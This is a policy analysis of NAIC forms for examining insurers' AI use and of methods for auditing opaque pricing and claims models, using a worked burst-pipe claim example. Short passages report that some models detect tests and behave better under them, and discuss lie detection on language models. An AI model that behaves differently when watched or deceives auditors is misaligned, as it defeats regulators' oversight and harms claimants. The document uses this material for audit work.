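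The NAIC also warns insurers to expect questions about the "outcomes" of any specific model. So a department that has issued the Bulletin has told insurers it may ask about results, although nearly everything on the list concerns how insurers manage and test their models.

The Bulletin "encourages" insurers to test for errors and bias but does not require them to. In the NAIC's survey of health insurers, published in 2025, 84% of respondents used AI or machine learning, and nearly a third did not regularly test their models for bias or discrimination. Earlier NAIC surveys found that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it.

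### The four exhibits of the Supplement

The NAIC working group presented version 5.0 of the Supplement on August 31, 2026. The forms are optional, and a department can shorten them or add its own questions, and use them in either a market conduct or a financial examination. In the forms, an AI *system* produces outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and can contain several AI *models*, the components that have learned from data.

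Examiners use Exhibit A to find out how much AI an insurer uses. For each of thirteen areas of the business, such as marketing, underwriting and claims, the insurer reports how many systems it has and how many it introduced recently. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those with a material financial impact, and describes what they are for. In a second part, examiners request an inventory of models with the insurer's risk rating for each.

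**Exhibit B** covers the AIS Program. The insurer either writes a narrative or completes a checklist that points to the relevant pages of its own documents.

Exhibit C contains 15 questions about each high-risk model the department selects, from its name and version number to its testing and any action regulators have taken over it.

Exhibit D lists 25 types of data, including aerial images, education, job history, social media and voice analysis. The insurer explains how its models use each type and where the data come from. An examiner who sees that a claims model uses ZIP codes can ask whether they stand in for race.

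The use-case column in Exhibit A may be more revealing than the counts. The Supplement's examples of pricing activities include price optimization, which many states restrict or ban. If an insurer lists price optimization in that column, an examiner has good reason to compare the insurer's prices with its actuaries' cost estimates.

### How an insurer might describe a claims-triage model

Suppose a home insurer uses three AI systems to handle claims. The first recommends that staff pay a water-damage claim quickly, send it to an adjuster or investigate it as a gradual leak. The second estimates repair costs from photographs. The third is a language model that compares reports with the policy, recommends a decision and drafts the letter. The insurer might complete the claims row of Exhibit A like this:

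| Exhibit A item | Answer |
|---|---|
| AI systems in use | 3 |
| Systems introduced in the past 12 months | 1 |
| Models with direct consumer impact | 1 generative or agentic, 2 other |
| Models with material financial impact | 1 other |
| Use cases | Sort water-damage claims; estimate repairs from photographs; recommend decisions and draft letters |

An examiner learns that software influences claims decisions and that one system is new, which is more than the homeowner with the burst pipe could discover. But the form doesn't record how many claims each model handles, so a model that handles 50 claims a year and one that handles 50,000 each count as one model.

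The single column for "generative/agentic" models would also group a model that drafts letters for an adjuster with an agent that pays or refuses claims without an adjuster, even though the rating agency AM Best told the working group in August that the two create different governance problems.

The count also depends on how the insurer describes a model. Under version 5.0, a model that suggests an answer "augments" a decision, so it has direct consumer impact. A model that provides information without suggesting an answer "supports" the decision, and the insurer can leave it out of the consumer columns. The triage model counts if it recommends an investigation. If it only displays an 87% probability that the leak was gradual, the insurer could classify it as support, though the adjuster would probably investigate either way.

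Suppose the examiner notices the new triage model and asks for Exhibit C. Here are some of the answers the insurer might give:

| Exhibit C question | Invented answer | What the examiner still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Water Triage 2.3 | Which earlier versions handled claims in the period under review |
| Role | Augments adjusters' decisions | How often adjusters reject its recommendation |
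| Start date | February 2026 | Whether denials rose afterwards |
| Risk level and description | High; could delay or deny a valid claim | How many valid claims it has delayed or denied |
| Limitations | Unsuitable for homes built before 1940 | Whether staff used it on those homes anyway |
| Testing | Agreed with adjusters on 94% of past claims; monthly drift checks | Whether the disagreements were concentrated in one group |
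| Legal review | Legal department approved it before launch | Whether its recommendations have led to unlawful decisions |
| Regulatory action | None | Whether there are violations that no regulator has found |

Several answers give the examiner something to test. She could compare denial rates before and after February 2026. She could also list every claim from a home built before 1940 and check whether the insurer ran the model on it. Both tests cover the whole population of claims, and the examiner wouldn't have thought of them without the form.

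The testing answer is less informative than it looks. Suppose the insurer receives 20,000 water-damage claims a year and the model disagrees with good adjusters on 6% of them, or 1,200. Suppose those errors include all 200 claims from the homes with unusual plumbing described earlier. The other 1,000 errors are spread over 19,800 claims, an error rate of about 5%. The insurer could truthfully report 94% agreement even though the model gets every claim from the homes with unusual plumbing wrong.

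If the past adjusters also misjudged those claims, the model could match their decisions on all 200 and still be wrong. The insurer should have independent experts judge a sample of claims without seeing the model's recommendations. An examiner who learned about the unusual plumbing from complaints could ask for the error rate for that group alone.

### Evidence of controls and evidence of results

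Most of the Supplement is about how the insurer controls its models rather than what happens to customers. The checklist in Exhibit B has 16 items on the contents of the AIS Program, and none covers how many people a model affected or how often it was wrong. In response, the insurer might describe how it evaluates the risk of bad outcomes, trains employees and oversees vendors. In Exhibit C, the questions on testing and past regulatory action come closest to covering results, but an insurer can answer the testing questions without giving figures for live decisions.

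The narrative version of Exhibit B includes a question about whether there is a "human in the loop". Cigna could have answered yes for its PxDx system, because doctors signed the denials. Reporters found, from measurements of the actual reviews, that those doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

An earlier draft covered consumer complaints in Exhibit A. Regulators moved the subject to Exhibit B in December 2025, according to the NAIC's minutes. Miguel Romero, an NAIC staff member, said regulators still wanted complaint information but that this form might not be the best place to collect it. An examiner learns little from a policy for tracking complaints without also asking for the complaints.

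Questions about controls are still useful because they can reveal that nobody is responsible for a model, or that the insurer never tested it, before enough customers are harmed for the problem to appear in the data. Evidence of how the controls work in practice is more useful. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told the working group that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence, and that an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged or stopped a model. An insurer could easily pick out a single example, so an examiner should ask how often this happened.

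For the triage model, the department could request five figures for each version:

- the number of claims it scored
- the share it recommended for each treatment
- the share of its recommendations that adjusters rejected
- the average time to payment for each treatment
- the share of denials that the insurer later reversed

None of these figures would prove a violation. If adjusters reject only 1% of recommendations, the model may be very accurate, or the adjusters may not be reading the files. But the examiner could use the figures to choose which files to open, and an insurer that records its model's outputs could easily produce these figures.

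### Who decides that a model is high-risk

Exhibit C covers high-risk models, and the insurer sets the criteria for that label. An insurer could rate the triage model moderate because an adjuster approves every denial. Version 5.0 is meant to prevent this by having insurers report *inherent* risk, the risk before any controls. The department can also request the insurer's risk assessment method and full inventory, so it can question a low rating or ask about a model the insurer did not label high-risk.

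The definition of inherent risk is better suited to assessing solvency than customer treatment. It refers to economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting but doesn't specify whose loss counts. A model that wrongly denies claims saves the insurer money, at least until a court or regulator intervenes. Version 5.0 defines materiality as the dollar amount that would influence an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position. By that measure, the $2 million a year that 50,000 drivers lost because of a faulty model in an earlier example would be immaterial to a large insurer.

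The term "Adverse Consumer Outcome" is also a problem, because both the Bulletin and the Supplement use it to mean a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. Examiners who use the checklist to ask how an insurer evaluates the risk of such outcomes are in effect asking how it evaluates the risk that it is breaking the law. Few insurers will volunteer that the risk is high. An insurer that believes its water-damage denials are lawful can honestly answer that it has found no adverse outcomes, even if its model is wrong about hundreds of leaks.

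The Bulletin has a separate term for the severity of economic harm, "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers". The drafters deleted it from version 5.0 after an insurers' trade group pointed out that the forms never used it. Adding a question that used the term would have been more helpful.

Regulators have a reasonable reply to many of these criticisms. The Supplement is meant to help them decide where to look further, and the NAIC's instructions leave the rest of the examination to its existing handbooks. At the December 2025 meeting, Daniel Mathis of Iowa's insurance department said that regulators base their work on risk and do not spend time on systems with little impact. On this view, Exhibit A is like a complaint index in the early stages of market analysis, which is not expected to prove a violation.

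The reply works well for claims, because once an examiner knows about the triage model, she can read the files it scored and apply the usual standards for documentation, timeliness and investigation. It works less well for unfair discrimination, because an examiner who finds a suspicious pricing model often has no official outcome test to apply, even in Colorado. A screening form can also miss a model if the insurer classes it as support or gives it a low rating, so the department should check a few of those classifications itself.

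### The pilot in twelve states

In December 2025, regulators expected ten states to test the forms. Twelve took part in the pilot, which began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. They were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Staff from these states met almost every week and received training in data science and AI governance.

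Some states included the forms in market conduct or financial examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as separate questionnaires. By June, some states were reviewing answers to Exhibits A and B, and at least one had moved on to Exhibit C. When a company belonged to a larger group, states coordinated to avoid sending it the same questions twice.

Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer at Faegre Drinker, said regulators mostly wanted to "get smart about how insurers are using AI", according to Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*. *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, from the law firm Foley, advised more caution, calling a request to take part "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence whom regulators examine and about what. Both descriptions could be accurate, since regulators can't easily ignore what they learn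 about an insurer's use of AI when they choose whom to examine next.

Trade groups had asked for a voluntary pilot with no penalties for any compliance problems it uncovered. Barbara Richardson of Arizona agreed that participation should be optional, but had concerns about ruling out compliance findings. She suggested limiting any protection to issues strictly related to the forms. Complete immunity would have been hard to defend if a company's answers showed it was denying valid claims.

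Feedback from the pilot led to most of the changes in version 5.0. The main ones were:

- separate columns in Exhibit A for different types of model, and for consumer and financial impact
- an explicit request for a model inventory, which the previous version had only implied
- page references in Exhibit B, so that examiners can check the insurer's answers against its documents
- new questions on explaining AI recommendations and on overseeing vendors' models
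- clearer definitions, including new ones for agentic AI and direct consumer impact

The AI Systems Evaluation Tool also has a new name. The NAIC's August *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) calls it a "Supplement," which emphasizes that the forms add to existing examination procedures and don't replace them.

These changes show that the pilot tested whether insurers could understand the questions. In its account of the revisions, the NAIC mentions no violation or harmful model that examiners found using the forms. Such findings would be the best test of the Supplement, though six months may have been too short to produce them.

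The working group planned to publish version 6.0 in October for 14 days of comment, and to consider version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting in Dallas on November 14–17, 2026. A search in early December found no copy of either version and no report of a vote, so it is unclear what changed or whether the NAIC has adopted the Supplement. Adoption would make the forms more uniform and probably more common, but departments can already ask the same questions under their own examination powers.

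### The dispute over generalized linear models

Insurers have long set rates with generalized linear models (GLMs), statistical formulas with readable weights. In a common type, the expected loss is

expected loss = *e*^(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …),

where each *x* is a fact about the customer and each *b* is its weight. If living in a certain territory has a weight of 0.18, it multiplies the expected loss by *e*^0.18, or about 1.20. An examiner can read the 20% increase directly from the formula.

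An early draft of the forms excluded generalized linear models (GLMs), as Lindsey Stephani of the insurers' association NAMIC reminded regulators in December 2025. Version 5.0 includes them but gives them their own columns in Exhibit A. A regulator who sees that an insurer uses only GLMs can decide to stop at Exhibit A.

In a July 2026 letter, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) argued that traditional predictive models should be left out because they are transparent, well understood and already subject to oversight. It said including them would add a lot of reporting "without providing commensurate regulatory value". It cited the European insurance regulator EIOPA, which had concluded that the risks of generalized linear models (GLMs) come mainly from governance and business practices, not from the models' structure.

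The working group answered in version 5.0 that GLMs "are not without risk of causing unfair discrimination" and also need good data, validation and monitoring. The group is right to include them. Although the 20% territory increase is easy to read, the formula doesn't show whether territory stands in for race. EIOPA's conclusion also supports the regulators more than the ACLI. If the risk comes from governance and business practices, which most of the Supplement covers, the questionnaire should include GLMs.

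The ACLI's argument is stronger for the detailed forms. A department may already have reviewed a pricing formula as part of a rate filing, in which case Exhibit C would repeat some of that work. The separate columns are a sensible compromise, as long as examiners do not treat "only GLMs" as proof that the models are harmless.

The same letter asked regulators to exclude rule-based models and fixed formulas from the definition of an AI system, which could exempt software like PxDx. Version 5.0 may already miss some of this software because it defines an AI *model* as one that learns from data. If PxDx only matches diagnosis codes with procedure codes, an insurer could count it as a system but enter zero in every model column. An examiner interested in automated denials should ask about all software that recommends or makes denials, whether or not it qualifies as AI.

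### Burden, scope and confidentiality

Insurers' trade groups have criticized the project since its early drafts. The ACLI called Exhibit D "overly broad, operationally burdensome, and of limited regulatory value" and asked the NAIC to delete it or restrict it to high-risk systems. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association wanted the forms to focus on high-risk AI. Anthony Habayeb of Monitaur, an AI governance company, suggested replacing the counts in Exhibit A with yes-or-no questions.

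The working group kept the model counts in Exhibit A because it decided the exhibit should give regulators an overall inventory, from which they could pick models for closer attention. This makes sense, because if insurers reported only the models they considered high-risk, examiners could not check those judgements. An insurer that already keeps an inventory can submit it instead of completing the form. An insurer that can't count its models has a more serious problem than the work of completing the form, and Karlinsky told regulators that some companies may not be able to identify all of theirs.

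Trade groups also objected to using a single set of forms for financial and market conduct examinations, which have different purposes and legal powers. Matt Gendron of Rhode Island replied that financial risk and consumer harm can't be separated. Romero said regulators had too few resources to build two sets and could split them later. The trade groups have a point. The solvency-based definitions of risk and materiality result directly from combining the two kinds of examination, and they make the forms less useful for protecting customers.

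The ACLI wanted regulators to accept any answers that an insurer had given to the same questions within the past 12 months. Dan Bumpus of Virginia worried that old answers could mislead examiners, because companies' operations change quickly. The final wording lets regulators accept an earlier submission if it is "still current and applicable". A fixed 12-month period would be too long for a model that the insurer updates every month.

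Confidentiality was one of the most important issues for Snyder's members. State law generally protects what insurers disclose in an examination, but in many states it gives much less protection to rate filings. Regulators therefore removed the Supplement's references to reviewing products and policy forms, so that departments would use it mainly in examinations. Confidentiality probably makes insurers more candid about weaknesses in their models. But customers, researchers and other industries that use similar software will learn little from insurers' answers unless departments publish summaries.

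### Whether AI in insurance needs a new law

On May 12, 2025, the NAIC asked for comments on whether to write a model law on AI, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Update on NAIC's Consideration of AI Model Law for Insurers* (2025). It received 33 letters. Members of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025) discussed them in September and disagreed about what to do next.

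Iowa Commissioner Doug Ommen thought a model law was premature because regulators would first learn from the Bulletin and the new forms what was missing. Colorado Commissioner Michael Conway wanted to act before other state or federal bodies stepped in, and said insurance regulators needed to "fill that void". He considered disclosure to consumers a logical first step but wanted the group to go further. Colton Schulz of North Dakota asked for an analysis of what a law could cover that the Bulletin does not. The group settled on an internal survey about transparency.

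The forms in Ommen's approach mostly record controls, so they may not reveal whether the law lets harmful results go unpunished. Conway's approach could produce a law that requires more documents without setting any test for outcomes. Schulz's analysis would help with both problems, especially if it started with real denials and prices and identified which of them existing law doesn't cover.

Consumer representatives at the NAIC focused on what customers can find out and whom they can reach. Peter Kochenburger of the Southern University Law Center said there was "virtually no transparency" for consumers beyond the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970s law that covers only some of the data insurers now use. Eric Ellsworth described a "nobody home" problem, in which several departments and vendors each run part of a process and no one understands enough of it to help the customer. If the homeowner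 with the burst pipe called her insurer, the adjuster might not know why the triage model had flagged her claim, and the team that built the model would never speak to her.

Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik, a lawyer at Eversheds Sutherland, suggested Colorado's 2026 AI law as a possible solution. She said it requires companies to name a trained person with authority to override important automated decisions. An examiner could easily test this by asking who that person is and how many decisions they have overridden.

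NCOIL, an association of lawmakers, has proposed a narrower law about claims. Its draft of June 17, 2025, is based on two Florida bills that failed that year. Before an insurer denies a claim, a person with legal authority to deny it would have to analyse the facts and the policy independently, check the AI's output for accuracy and review any earlier human decisions on the claim. AI could not be the sole basis for denying or reducing a claim. The insurer would have to keep records of the review, including the information the AI provided, and give the customer a contact in the denial letter.

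Four insurance trade associations opposed the draft in a joint letter. They argued that different types of insurance use AI differently, that existing laws apply regardless of the technology used, and that NCOIL should first identify a risk those laws miss. The American Medical Association supported the draft, citing health insurers' use of AI to deny coverage with little or no human oversight. NCOIL planned to continue the discussion in November 2025.

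The ban on AI as the sole basis is probably the least useful part of the draft. An insurer could comply on paper by having an adjuster approve each recommendation and putting the same sentence in every denial letter, stating that AI was not the sole basis. The record-keeping rule is much more useful. It would put the triage model's output next to the adjuster's own analysis in the homeowner's file, so an examiner could sample files to see whether the adjusters had added anything. The existing documentation standard doesn't clearly require this.

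In November 2026 the insurance department of California, one of the pilot states, sent insurers its own survey on how they use and govern AI, with answers due on December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). It will also hold a public workshop on December 15. The department plans to use the results to decide whether consumers need further safeguards, which suggests that it is not yet sure the existing rules and forms are sufficient.

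## Opaque models and what an examiner can still establish

An insurer can answer every question on the NAIC's forms and still be unable to say why its software recommended denying a particular claim. A model is opaque if an examiner can't trace its individual outputs to reasons. A legal demand for records removes only some of the causes of opacity.

### Five causes of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning. A company may keep its model secret, the reader may lack the training to understand it, or its mathematics may not correspond to reasoning a person could follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls these intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell argued that choosing the right remedy requires recognizing these differences. An examiner who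 arrives a year after the decision faces two more causes of opacity: a language model can give different answers about the same file, and the insurer may have replaced the version it used for that decision.

| Cause | Example | Does the power to compel records remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | An insurer withholds its pricing formula | Yes, for anything the insurer holds |
| Lack of expertise | The examiner has the code but can't read it | No, the department has to train or hire people |
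| Complexity | Hundreds of small rules interact to set one price | No, but the examiner can test how the model behaves |
| Randomness | The same claim file produces different recommendations | No, but saved outputs show what happened each time |
| Change | The insurer has replaced the model that set the price | Only if someone kept the old version |

An examiner's power to compel disclosure fully overcomes secrecy, except where a vendor holds the model and refuses access. Where a model's outputs vary randomly or the model has since changed, that power works only if the insurer had already saved what the examiner needs.

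### Four systems under the same examination

An examiner can ask four questions about any automated decision. Can she reconstruct the input, the output and what happened next? Can she explain which facts produced the result? Can she repeat the decision and get the same result? Can the insurer correct the system without causing new faults?

| | GLM that sets prices | Boosted-tree model that sets prices | Language model that summarizes claim files | Agent that approves payments |
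|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Yes, from the weights and the customer's data | Yes, from the saved model and data | Only with the saved prompt, documents and summary | Only with a log of every step |
| Explain | Yes | Approximately | Not reliably | Not reliably, though the log shows the order of events |
| Repeat | Exactly | Exactly, with the same version | Not always | Only in a test copy with recorded responses |
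| Correct | Change a weight | Retrain or restrict the model, then retest | Change the instructions or the model, then retest | Also restrict its permissions and repair past payments |

With a generalized linear model, the examiner can work out the expected loss with little more than a calculator. If the base cost is $600, the territory factor is 1.20 and the factor for an old roof is 1.10, the expected loss is 600 × 1.20 × 1.10 = $792. If the territory factor is unlawful, the insurer removes it and the expected loss falls to $660.

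A **boosted-tree model** consists of hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier trees. One tree might add $14 for a house over 40 years old with a roof over 15 years old, and the price is the sum of all the trees' contributions. The examiner can trace a customer through every branch and reproduce the price to the cent. But a list of 500 small adjustments, many using the same variables, isn't a reason she can compare with the law. The model is also harder to correct, because if the insurer deletes ZIP code and retrains, the new trees may recover much of the ZIP code's effect from another variable, such as distance to the nearest fire station.

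A language model that summarizes claim files may be easier to examine than its complexity suggests, because the examiner can compare the summary with the documents. Suppose the homeowner's plumber wrote that a fitting was corroded but that the burst pipe had split that morning. If the summary mentions only the corrosion, anyone can see what is missing. The examiner can establish that the adjuster relied on a misleading summary without explaining why the model left out the split.

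An agent that approves payments might read the repair estimate, look up the policy limit, call a depreciation tool and send $6,200. If the right amount was $9,000, the mistake could have come from any of those steps. Running the agent again won't show which one if the insurer has since updated the depreciation tool, and it could send a second payment. The examiner needs a log of each request and response to give a test copy of the agent the same responses the original received.

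In minutes of an August 2026 meeting from the NAIC (2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best divided AI into three types, and suggested what evidence an insurer should be able to show for each:

| Type | What it does | Evidence that the insurer controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Scores, ranks, classifies or flags | When performance slipped, the insurer changed a threshold, restricted the model or added human review |
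| Generative | Summarizes, extracts or drafts | The insurer retested the system after a vendor updated the model, and reviews important outputs more closely |
| Agentic | Works through several steps and can change other systems | The insurer has tested permissions, can reconstruct actions from logs, and can stop the agent and return to a safe state |

The two pricing models are predictive, the summarizer is generative, and the payment agent is agentic. Imsirovic cautioned that these labels don't indicate how much is at stake. A pricing formula can overcharge 50,000 drivers, while an agent that answers common questions may do little harm. He suggested judging each use by how important the decision is, how autonomous the system is, how well the insurer can explain results, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on outside companies.

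Most of the AI agents Imsirovic had seen in insurance were early pilots in low-stakes work, such as chatbots and research assistance, though that may not last. He cited a review of more than 177,000 agent tools by the UK AI Security Institute, working with the Bank of England. Tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter of usage to 65% in 16 months. The number of servers through which agents can make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

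### Why a language model can change its answer

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice, and at zero the model always takes the most probable candidate. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains why, even at zero, the output often isn't repeatable on a shared server. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the make-up of the batch can change how the computer carries out and rounds its sums. When two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

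*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 questions drawn from federal appeals in which the judges had disagreed. Each model was asked each question 20 times with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to each argument.

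Those models are now old, and newer ones can be much steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91% of them. The remaining disagreement seems to be mostly in close cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that changed its verdict on about 3% of answers to chemistry questions over five passes, and every change involved an answer it had scored near 50%. This is only moderately reassuring for claims, because disputed claims tend to be the close ones.

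### A denial in three runs out of ten

Suppose an examiner takes the file on the burst pipe and runs the insurer's language model on it ten times, with the same documents and instructions. Seven runs recommend payment because the water appeared suddenly, and three recommend denial because the corrosion suggests a gradual leak. When the homeowner made her claim, the insurer ran the model once and got a denial.

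The paper file contains the photographs, the plumber's report, a well-argued recommendation and the adjuster's approval. It would probably pass the Handbook's documentation standard, but an examiner couldn't tell from it that the model usually recommends paying this claim. Given 1,000 equally close claims, the model would recommend denying about 300, and no fact in the files would distinguish those customers from the other 700.

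The file could also omit repeated runs of the model. If someone at the insurer ran it up to five times and kept the first denial, the chance of getting a denial would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The saved recommendation would look the same as one from a single run, so the insurer needs to log every run, including those it discards.

Running the same file ten times gives only a rough estimate of how often the model recommends denial. If three of the ten runs end in denial, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence, and an examiner who wants a more precise figure should run the file a hundred times. But a mixed result in ten runs is enough to prove that the recommendation isn't stable.

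An unstable recommendation may be unlawful, since a denial that depends on how a server rounded its sums is arguably "arbitrary" in the Model Bulletin's sense. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare their results to a Virginia judge who decided a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from office by the state's supreme court. An insurer could answer that adjusters disagree too. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of language models on invented insurance claims, two pairs of claims experts judged the same files independently, and the experts in each pair agreed on about 91% of the individual questions.

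The insurer's answer has some force, but an insurer can measure a model's inconsistency in minutes, which it can't do with an adjuster who remembers the file. It could also take the majority verdict of nine runs, which would cut the chance of a denial on this file from 30% to about 10%. The outcome would be more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since the minority may be right. A better use of repeated runs is to identify close cases and give them to an adjuster who hasn't seen any recommendation.

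### The record an examiner would need

An examiner can run this test only if the insurer saved what the model received. For the burst pipe, a sufficient record would look like this:

| Part of the record | What it contains for this claim | What the examiner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Photographs, plumber's report, claim form | Whether the model had the relevant facts |
| Model version and settings | Exact version, temperature, date and time | Which other claims the same version handled |
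| Prompt | The full instructions, including any hidden from the adjuster | Whether the insurer steered the model towards denials |
| Retrieved documents | The policy clauses that the software looked up | Whether it used this customer's policy |
| Output | Every recommendation and draft, including discarded ones | Whether someone ran the model until it recommended denial |
| Actions | Letters sent, payments made, fields changed, with the tools' responses | Which step caused the loss |
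| Human review | Who reviewed it, when, what they opened and what they changed | Whether the adjuster made an independent decision |

Settings belong in the record because they can change what a system does even when the model stays the same. Imsirovic cited tests in which frontier models performed 59% better on simulated cyberattacks after the testers raised the computing budget tenfold without retraining the models. An insurer that records only the model's name would miss a change like that.

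Some of this evidence disappears quickly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank the evidence from AI systems by how fast it decays. The full text that a language model received, including the documents the software retrieved, is usually lost once the request ends unless the operator logs it. Policy databases and agents' memories survive longer, but their contents change. The model's weights and training data are the most durable, but the company that built the model usually holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a verifiable, time-stamped link between each output and the exact model version and settings that produced it, because a vendor may update a model without telling anyone.

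Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the problem with an imaginary financial adviser whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the firm supplies, then learns that the vendor has already changed the model. An insurance examiner would be in a much stronger position because she can compel the firm to hand over its logs, prompts and retrieved documents. She would then see roughly what the insurer sees, but if the insurer knows little about its own system, she will too.

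The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. A US insurance department could ask for the items in the table under its existing powers, but if the insurer never saved them, the department may only be able to cite it for poor documentation. Saving these records would also duplicate medical and financial details that the insurer must then protect.

### Paired cases, replays and planted claims

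An examiner can learn a lot about a model by observing its behavior, without looking inside it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that this approach suits AI better than people, because an auditor can easily put many questions to the same system.

In a **paired test**, the examiner changes one fact in a claim file and keeps everything else the same. If a homeowner's claim is denied with one ZIP code and paid with another, location influenced the result, even if the insurer says the model doesn't use it. If the plumber's report changes from "the pipe split this morning" to "the pipe has dripped for months" and the recommendation stays the same, the model didn't account for a fact that should matter.

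*InsClaimBench* applies paired tests on a large scale, with 3,780 invented car, property and health claims, including 3,405 pairs in which selected facts differ. Six language models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, compared with 97% for human experts on a sample. All six did worst on identifying the event and its cause, which is the issue in the burst-pipe claim. When a changed fact should have altered one of the main intermediate findings, the models got the new finding wrong 29% to 40% of the time, even though they had been right before the change. Real files are messier than invented ones, and stronger models are already available, so these figures don't establish the error rate of any insurer's system. The more lasting lesson is that a payout can be correct even when a finding behind it is wrong. When both payouts in a pair were right but an intermediate finding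 should have changed, the models misjudged that finding 27% to 68% of the time.

When a model can give different outputs for the same input, an examiner needs to repeat each paired test many times. If the model denies a claim in 3 of 10 runs with one ZIP code and 5 of 10 with another, the difference could easily be chance. If it denies the claim in 30 of 100 runs with the first ZIP code and 50 of 100 with the second, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

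A **replay** runs past files through the system again. A GLM or boosted-tree model should reproduce the recorded price exactly, and if it doesn't, the insurer has supplied the wrong version, the wrong data or an incomplete account of how it sets prices. For a language model, the examiner compares the recorded answer with the range of answers from many runs. She can also replay the same files through the old and new versions to see whose claims an update affected. But replays need a working copy of the old version. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns researchers that vendors change their systems without notice and advises them to archive the raw outputs. This is sensible advice for insurers too.

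A **planted case** is an invented claim with a known correct answer that goes through the live process. It tests the whole process, including the software, the adjuster and the letter to the claimant. A few senior people at the insurer would have to know about it, so that nobody sends real money or reports the examiner for fraud, but the staff who handle claims shouldn't. Some recent models can detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in an announced test is weak evidence of how a system treats real customers. Replaying real files and planting claims that look ordinary can reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

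All these tests can find a problem only if the examiner thinks of the right case, so she still needs complaints and database searches to suggest what to test.

### How much access an examiner needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send questions and read answers. With only that access, they can't test every possible input, so they miss rare failures. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper recommends "white-box" access to a model's internal workings and "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, data and the results of internal tests.

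The law already gives insurance examiners much of the outside-the-box access, whereas auditors of the leading AI developers mostly depend on what the developer chooses to allow, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Whether examiners also need to look inside the model depends on what they want to find out. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying how much each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

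Access to the model's internals barely helped in measuring the gap between two groups' average results. It reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference in outputs. An insurance department that wants to compare prices or denials between groups should therefore ask for more customer records before it argues about access to the internals.

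But when a dishonest developer answered queries with the model's response to some other input, auditors who saw only the final yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's internal layers helped considerably. An insurance examiner can also guard against this trick by comparing what the insurer's system produces in her tests with the prices and letters customers have already received, which the insurer can no longer alter.

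Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies told by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 examples but no access to the model's internals scored 0.90 on average, and those with 100 examples and access to one internal layer scored 0.92. But auditors trained on one type of lie did much worse on others, falling from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access. An examiner can't yet rely on a lie detector to determine whether a model's account of a claim is honest.

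### The limits of explanations

Insurers often offer an explanation that a separate method produced after the decision. One of the most widely used methods for pricing and credit models is SHAP, which divides a prediction among the variables behind it. Suppose a typical customer pays $900. Moving her to a different territory adds $100, giving her a worse credit score adds $60, and doing both adds $240, because the model charges extra for the combination. Territory contributes $100 if it comes first and 240 − 60 = $180 if it comes after the score. SHAP takes the average:

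territory = (100 + 180) ÷ 2 = $140

credit score = (60 + 140) ÷ 2 = $100

The two amounts depend on whom the analyst treats as typical and how the analyst presents the variables, so they are less exact than their sum of $240 suggests. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) examined a model that predicted people's incomes. For one person, age was the most important variable, but it fell to fifth place when they grouped ages into 12 bands for the explanation without changing the model. Merging some racial categories could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing. An insurer could group variables this way to hide its reliance on a protected characteristic, so an examiner should ask for the raw variables and calculate the SHAP values herself.

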